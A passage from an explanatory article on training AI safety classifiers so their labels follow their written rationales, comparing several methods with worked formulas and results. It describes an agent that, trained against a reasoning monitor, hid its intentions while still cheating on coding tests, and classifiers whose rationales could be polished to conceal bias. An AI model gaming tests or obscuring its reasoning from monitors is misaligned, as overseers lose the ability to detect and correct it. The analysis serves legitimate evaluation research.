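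The least direct method is to train on good examples. Most moderation datasets contain items and labels but no rationales, so Wang and colleagues gave a teacher model the policy, the item and the correct label, and asked it to write a rationale. A judge model scored each rationale on how well it was grounded in the policy and how well it entailed the label, and the researchers kept the examples whose combined score passed a threshold. They then trained ConsisGuard to reproduce those rationales and labels.

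Both parts of the filter improved accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 81.58 on user prompts with the full filter, 80.88 without the entailment score and 79.90 without the grounding score. Removing rationales that misapplied the policy therefore seems to have helped more than removing those that didn't support their labels.

Because the filter uses a weighted average, some contradictory examples could pass. With equal weights, a rationale that scores 10 for grounding and 4 for entailment has the same average as one that scores 7 for both. A developer who mainly wants to teach the final step could set a separate minimum score for entailment.

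After perfect filtering, the item and the rationale both support the label in every remaining example. A classifier that uses its own rationale to choose a label would fit these examples well, but so would one that ignores the rationale and uses only the item. Distinguishing between the two would require training examples in which the item and the rationale support different labels.

The rationale also takes up most of the output. Liu and colleagues, who developed REALGUARD, found that reasoning made up about 94% of the output of the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner. If training weights every token equally, nearly all of the training signal concerns the wording of the rationale.

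### Preferences between whole outputs

GuardReasoner's second training stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO). This method takes two outputs for the same item and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. In the GuardReasoner study, Liu and colleagues paired a correctly labelled output with a wrongly labelled one for each item on which the model's labels varied. The loss for each pair is

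−α log σ(β × (Δ preferred − Δ rejected)).

Δ is an output's log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability under a fixed reference model. β sets the strength of the training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The weight α is larger for items that the model got wrong more often.

What a pair teaches depends on the rationales that happen to come with its labels. For the boiler post, where "safe" is correct, a pair could take any of these forms:

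| Rationale with the preferred label, "safe" | Rationale with the rejected label, "unsafe" | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| The exception applies | The rule forbids it | Apply the policy correctly |
| The exception applies | The exception applies | Follow the rationale |
| The rule forbids it | The rule forbids it | Contradict the rationale |

Both outputs in a pair could also contradict themselves, but that should be rare. Most pairs will look like the top row if contradictions are uncommon, but they may be more common than usual on these borderline items. A developer could avoid the pairs in the bottom row by checking that each preferred label follows from its rationale.

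Nghiem and colleagues instead built their pairs by having a model write an explanation for each post's correct label and one for every incorrect label. They then used DPO to train the classifier to prefer the explanation for the correct label. With three possible labels, each post gives two pairs. For Llama, trained with 256 examples per label, this raised F1 on HateXplain from 0.58 to 0.64.

The method relies on the model's tendency to argue for whatever label it is given, which the researchers call sycophantic. Since the rejected explanation is meant to support its own wrong label, these pairs teach the model to prefer a correct argument over an incorrect one, but don't directly teach it to avoid contradictions between its rationale and its label.

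Nghiem and colleagues found few contradictions in the trained models, but they did not report the rate before DPO, so the low rate could have come from DPO, the earlier training on explanations, or the base models.

Pairs that differ only in their labels, as in the middle row of the table, would target the final step more directly. But if the rationale misreads the rule, the label that follows from it is incorrect, so the developer has to choose between rewarding consistency and rewarding accuracy.

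### Paying for agreement

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, aimed to make a model's answer consistent with its reasoning. They studied models that reason about a request and then answer the user, so their results concern replies, not safety labels. When given a harmful request in a language such as Nepali or Bengali, the models sometimes identified the danger in their reasoning but helped anyway. On one benchmark, this happened in 13.97% of Qwen3-8B's outputs in Nepali and none in English.

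Zhang and colleagues first tested whether poor reasoning caused the harmful replies. They replaced each model's reasoning about a non-English request with its reasoning about the English version. The average rate of harmful replies barely changed, from 16.09% to 16.03% for Qwen and from 8.41% to 7.99% for Gemma. They conclude that the models were failing to use their reasoning. However, the models often reasoned in English already, and much of the original reasoning may have reached the same conclusion as its replacement. Where the two agreed, swapping them can't show how much the reply depends on the reasoning.

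They then trained the models with a simple reward. GPT-4o-mini compared the reasoning with the reply and gave 1 if both took the same stance and 0 if they didn't. A model that planned to help with a harmful request and then helped earned the same reward as one that planned to refuse and then refused.

The training compares each output with others for the same request:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

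Suppose six of eight outputs are consistent. Each consistent output gets an advantage of about +0.58 and becomes more likely, while each inconsistent one gets about −1.73 and becomes less likely. If all eight are consistent, each gets an advantage of zero, even if all eight are harmful. GRPO, a widely used method, is based on comparing outputs within a group like this.

Although the reward did not measure safety, the models became safer. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, Qwen's average rate of harmful replies across four languages fell from 12.94% to 1.90%, and Gemma's fell from 7.70% to 1.03%. This is probably because the reasoning usually favoured refusal already, so the easiest way to make the reply agree with the reasoning was to refuse. In a model whose reasoning was usually wrong, the same reward could make the replies worse.

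Zhang and colleagues trained only a small set of parameters that seemed to matter more when the model reasoned than when it didn't. They also used the same reward to train an equal number of randomly selected parameters. Training the random set reduced Qwen's rate of harmful replies almost as much (to 1.90%, against 1.63% for the selected set, averaged over seven languages), but it raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 4.4% to 52%. With the selected set, that rate rose to 6.4%.

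A classifier trained only for agreement between its label and its rationale could get the maximum reward by labelling every post "unsafe" and always finding a rule to cite, which would make it useless to the forum. Training therefore also needs a reward for correct labels, or at least a check on false alarms.

### Paying for reasoning that corrects a label

*AdaGuard* describes a reward that depends on whether reasoning improved the label, using the earlier comparison of labels with and without reasoning.

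| Label without reasoning | Label with reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1.5 |
| Correct | Correct | +1.0 on hard cases, +0.8 on easy ones |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1.25 |

This comes closer than an agreement reward to testing whether the rationale affects the label, because the model could never earn the top reward if its reasoning never changed the label. But the comparison shows only that the label changed when the model wrote something. The model could write a rationale that argues for "unsafe", correctly change its label from "unsafe" to "safe", and still earn the top reward.

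A judge model partly guards against this by grading the reasoning from 1 to 5. The best grade raises the top reward from 1.5 to 2.25, and the worst halves it to 0.75. Even if the judge gave the worst grade to a rationale that contradicts a correct label, the output would still receive a higher reward than any output with a wrong label.

Bad writing can increase the penalty for a wrong label, but good writing can't reduce it. The developers added this limit so that the model couldn't earn a smaller penalty by defending a wrong label well. They also stopped good writing from increasing the reward for unnecessary reasoning.

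The reward clearly affected how often the model reasoned. Without the comparison, the Gemma version soon reasoned about nearly every policy. With the comparison and the quality judge, it reasoned about 37% of them, and its F1 was about 80 in both cases. The main results don't include how often its labels agreed with its rationales, so it is unclear whether the reward affected contradictions.

### Training the link inside the model

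ConsisGuard's second stage works on the function vectors described earlier, v_R for writing the rationale and v_Y for choosing the label. Wang and colleagues calculated target vectors, v_R* and v_Y*, from outputs that their judge had scored as highly consistent. The coupling loss is

‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η ‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖².

The terms before η pull each vector towards its target. The η term keeps the difference between the two vectors close to the difference between their targets, and η sets the weight of this term.

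Replacing the vectors with single numbers shows how the terms interact. Suppose the targets are 2 for the rationale and 5 for the label, a difference of 3. If the model's values are 3 and 6, each is off by 1 but the difference is still 3, so the loss is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If the values are 3 and 4, each is still off by 1, but the difference is now 1, so the loss is 1 + 1 + 4η. The η term therefore adds a penalty only when the difference between the model's two vectors departs from the difference between their targets.

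Training with this formula makes the model's typical activity resemble its activity on outputs that a judge considered consistent. It doesn't test whether the label on a particular post follows from the rationale for that post. If the model chose its labels from the post alone even in those consistent outputs, training would preserve that behavior.

Wang and colleagues add two other losses, one that keeps training the model on the filtered examples and one that keeps its outputs close to those of the first-stage model. They also tried aligning randomly chosen attention heads, which helped only a little. Aligning the model's last layer helped more, but less than the coupling loss did. The choice of heads therefore seems to matter for accuracy.

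### What ConsisGuard gained

These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter ConsisGuard, two versions of it trained with other methods, and the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner. Consistency is the judge's combined score out of 10. KTO is a method related to DPO that learns from single outputs marked good or bad.

| Classifier | F1, prompts | Consistency, prompts | F1, responses | Consistency, responses |
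|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B | 80.82 | n/a | 81.22 | n/a |
| Filtered examples only | 81.10 | 9.11 | 80.78 | 9.09 |
| ConsisGuard | 81.58 | 9.36 | 81.65 | 9.42 |
| DPO | 80.69 | 9.65 | 80.88 | 9.71 |
| KTO | 77.30 | 9.30 | 76.28 | 9.46 |

The coupling loss added 0.48 points of F1 on prompts and 0.87 on responses. Wang and colleagues give one score for each version, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is chance. Across three training runs of REALGUARD's 8-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was 0.71 on prompts and 0.33 on responses. If ConsisGuard varies about as much, the gain on prompts could easily be noise, while the gain on responses is more likely real.

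Wang and colleagues also report that filtering reduced both under-enforcement and over-enforcement, and that the coupling loss reduced them further. They used their judge's scores to select the training examples and the targets for the coupling loss, so part of the improvement may reflect the judge's preferences. Checking this would require repeating the count with a different judge or with human raters.

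DPO's results suggest that the consistency score is a poor target. DPO had the highest consistency on both prompts and responses, but ConsisGuard was more accurate on both. The contrast is starker for KTO, which scored slightly higher than ConsisGuard for consistency on responses but more than five points lower for F1.

Judge noise is a possible but weak explanation for DPO's lead of 0.29. The base model's score shifted by an unexplained 0.37 between two tables, which is more than DPO's lead. But ConsisGuard's score differed by only 0.03 between the same tables, so the scores may be steadier near the top of the scale.

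Wang and colleagues suggest that preference training improves surface consistency more than it strengthens the internal link, because DPO and KTO left a larger discrepancy between the function vectors. But the coupling loss trains those vectors directly, so ConsisGuard should do well on that measure whether or not its labels depend more on its rationales. A simpler possibility is that DPO taught the model to write fuller rationales. The judge deducts points for omitted harms, so a more thorough rationale can score higher even if the label doesn't change.

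### Training the label alone

In a training experiment on household safety, Lu and colleagues trained the label directly. They first used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. The model earned another 0.1 for using three headings in the right order and giving a valid verdict, and lost points for malformed, very short or very long outputs. The reward didn't depend on what the model wrote under the headings.

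Rewarding correct labels encourages a model to follow its rationale only if the rationale is right more often than the model's direct judgement. For example, a model whose rationales imply the right label 90% of the time and whose direct judgement is right 80% of the time gets more reward by following its rationales, but it would get more by ignoring them if the figures were reversed. In Na's comparison, classifiers with and without reasoning were almost equally accurate, in which case the reward would give the model little incentive to follow or ignore its rationale.

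Lu and colleagues then added Verdict Log-Odds Supervision (VLOS), which uses the probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

z = log P("Unsafe") − log P("Safe")

The loss is log(1 + e^(−z)) for an unsafe case and log(1 + e^z) for a safe one. For an unsafe case with z = 3, the model strongly favours the right answer and the loss is about 0.05. If z is −3 instead, the loss is about 3.05.

On 606 test cases, VLOS raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 87.1% to 95.4%. The cases come in pairs in which the same room is safe for one instruction and unsafe for another, and the share of pairs with both verdicts right rose from 74.3% to 90.8%. An 8-billion-parameter Ministral model reached the same final results, with accuracy rising from 90.4% and the share of pairs from 81.2%. Three training runs on Qwen gave similar results, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

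VLOS could nevertheless make the rationale less important. Lu and colleagues define z using a fixed template with the image and the instruction, without a rationale written by the model. The loss therefore trains the model to reach the right verdict without reasoning. The trained model may then already lean strongly toward one verdict before it writes a rationale, a situation Na suspects is common.

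Lu and colleagues audited the rationales of the 16 models in their benchmark, but not those of the models they trained with VLOS. They say VLOS preserves the structured rationale, and the reward does encourage the model to keep the headings. But a model could learn to label a lit candle near curtains unsafe, still write that it sees no hazard, and earn the full reward. Repeating the audit on the trained models would show whether this happens, if the audit covered correct verdicts as well as errors.

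### When training tidies the text

The main risk in all of this is that training improves the rationale's appearance and leaves the decision as it was. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 items and gets 500 wrong, and its rationale disagrees with its label on 200 items, including 120 of the errors. Training could remove all the disagreements in either of two ways:

| | Disagreements | Wrong labels | Errors found by reviewing disagreements |
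|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 500 | 120 |
| After training, if labels change to match | 0 | 460 | 0 |
| After training, if rationales change to match | 0 | 500 | 0 |

If the labels change, the classifier makes 40 fewer mistakes, because it corrects 120 wrong labels and makes 80 correct ones wrong. If the rationales change, it makes as many mistakes as before, and the operator loses a way to find 120 of them. The two outcomes differ in accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, so it is hard to tell from a small rise in F1 like ConsisGuard's which one occurred. Comparing the labels on those 200 items before and after training would be more informative.

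*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a real case in which training changed a model's written reasoning more than its behaviour. A monitor model read the reasoning of an AI agent working on coding tasks and looked for signs of cheating, such as a plan to pass the tests without solving the problem. When the researchers trained the agent too hard to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, the agent learned to hide its intentions and still cheated often. The researchers advise against putting strong training pressure directly on a model's reasoning.

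An agreement reward only partly resembles the OpenAI team's penalty. That team penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, so the agent could avoid the penalty by not mentioning the cheating. An agreement reward penalises a mismatch between label and rationale, which a classifier can fix without hiding its reasoning, by changing its label. A developer can also check labels against correct answers, whereas cheating that an agent doesn't mention may be hard to spot.

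Training for policy grounding is a closer parallel. A classifier might be more likely to label a post "unsafe" if it contains the name Mohammed, and its rationale might sometimes mention the name. The forum has no rule about names, so a judge would give that rationale a low score for grounding. Training could raise the score by teaching the classifier to cite the phone-number rule instead, while leaving the label the same. This would make the rationale less honest and the bias harder for an auditor to detect.

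OpenAI's decision not to put direct training pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning avoids this risk, but it also means the model's rationales sometimes cite rules the policy doesn't contain.

### Computing the label by rule

Another option is to have a short program choose the label instead of the model. On the forum, the model would answer three questions: whether the post contains a phone number, whether the number belongs to a private person, and whether a business advertises it. The program would then label the post "unsafe" if the answers were yes, yes and no, and "safe" otherwise. The label would always follow from the model's answers, without training for agreement.

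Parts of this design already exist. AdaGuard gives a separate verdict on each policy, and in the main evaluation its developers counted an item as a violation if the model judged that it violated any policy. The model still chose each verdict itself, after writing what the policy covers and how it applies.

To choose hazards for their benchmark, Lu and colleagues had people score the severity and likelihood of each possible accident from 1 to 5. A case counted as unsafe if the product of the two scores was at least 9, so an accident with a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 2 did not qualify. The researchers discarded cases below the threshold instead of calling them safe, but a working classifier has to label every post.

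This design is less flexible. It suits a rule about phone numbers better than a ban on "demeaning" language, where the model would still have to judge what is demeaning. Mistakes in the findings can also add up. If each of three findings is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 91% of the time, although not every mistake would change the label.

The rule also can't prevent a model from choosing findings to fit a label. A model that already leans towards "unsafe" might answer that the number is private because that answer produces an "unsafe" label. The operator would know that the findings determined the label, but not why the model reported them.

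### Explaining the decision with a separate model

REALGUARD's classifier reasons in internal vectors instead of words, feeding each vector back in before it gives a label. If someone wants an explanation, a separate 1-billion-parameter model writes one from the original conversation and those vectors.

During training, Liu and colleagues blocked the explanation model's errors from affecting the classifier, so training for better explanations can't change how the classifier decides or teach it to hide anything. The 8-billion-parameter version is also fast, labeling an item in about 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for GuardReasoner. An explanation adds about 245 milliseconds when someone asks for it.

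A judge model rated 87.73% of the explanations for the 8-billion-parameter classifier acceptable, and 86.45% of those for the 3-billion-parameter version. People who reviewed 386 explanations agreed with the judge's ratings 94.8% of the time. These are good results for readability and relevance, but they don't show that the explanations describe the classifier's decisions.

An explanation model that saw the conversation but nothing from the classifier still produced acceptable explanations 83.75% of the time. Adding the classifier's vectors raised this by about 3 to 4 percentage points. Most of an explanation's quality therefore seems to come from reading the conversation sensibly. Mayne and colleagues similarly found that explanations of one model were nearly as helpful when another model wrote them.

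Liu and colleagues compared the labels that the judge inferred from the larger classifier's explanations with the correct labels, and found an F1 of 83.86. This score doesn't measure whether the explanations agree with the classifier's own labels. If the classifier wrongly labelled a post "unsafe" and the explanation argued for "safe", the explanation would count as a success.

Such cases could well occur, because the explanation model learned from rationales written for correct labels and its input does not include the classifier's final label. An operator who adopts this design has no assurance that the explanation and the label agree, and would need to count disagreements separately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be useful without being causally faithful.

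### Editing the rationale to see whether the label follows

A developer can change the rationale and keep the item the same to test whether training has strengthened the link between rationale and label. For the boiler post, the classifier might write, "A business advertises this number on its van, so the exception applies." The developer would replace this with "This is Dave's home number, and no business advertises it", then let the classifier continue to its label. If the label changes from "safe" to "unsafe", it depends on the rationale, at least for that post.

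The tester should remove any phrase that names the label, such as "so the post is safe". Otherwise the classifier could pass the test by copying the label from the rationale. The test also needs edits that don't change the meaning, such as rewording a sentence, to show how often the label changes when it shouldn't.

Suppose the disagreement rate falls from 2% to 0.2% after training. Before training, the tester edits 400 rationales and finds that reversing a key fact changes 30% of labels, while rewording changes 5%. If the figures after training are 60% and 5%, the label has become much more dependent on the rationale. If they are still 30% and 5%, training has probably changed only the text of the rationales. With 400 edits, these figures have a margin of error of at most about five percentage points. When the classifier's probabilities are available, the tester can also measure how far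 each edit moves z, which would reveal smaller effects.

A classifier can be right to keep its label after a tester edits its rationale. The boiler post plainly says that the number is on a van, so a good classifier might ignore a rationale that says otherwise. The tester should therefore include edits that correct a mistaken rationale, where the item and the new rationale both support a different label, to see whether better reasoning leads to better labels. Edits that introduce a mistake show how easily the classifier could be misled, which matters if an attacker can influence the rationale it writes.

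Cox and colleagues substituted misleading reasoning for a model's own, which shows that it is practical to test whether a label follows an edited rationale. Zhang and colleagues also swapped the reasoning, but their test would be more informative if the new reasoning supported the opposite reply. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report such a test on the models they trained. To keep the test independent, the edits should come from people or from a model that wasn't involved in the training. They should also cover policies the classifier hasn't seen. Once a developer starts training on edited rationales, the test needs new kinds of edits.
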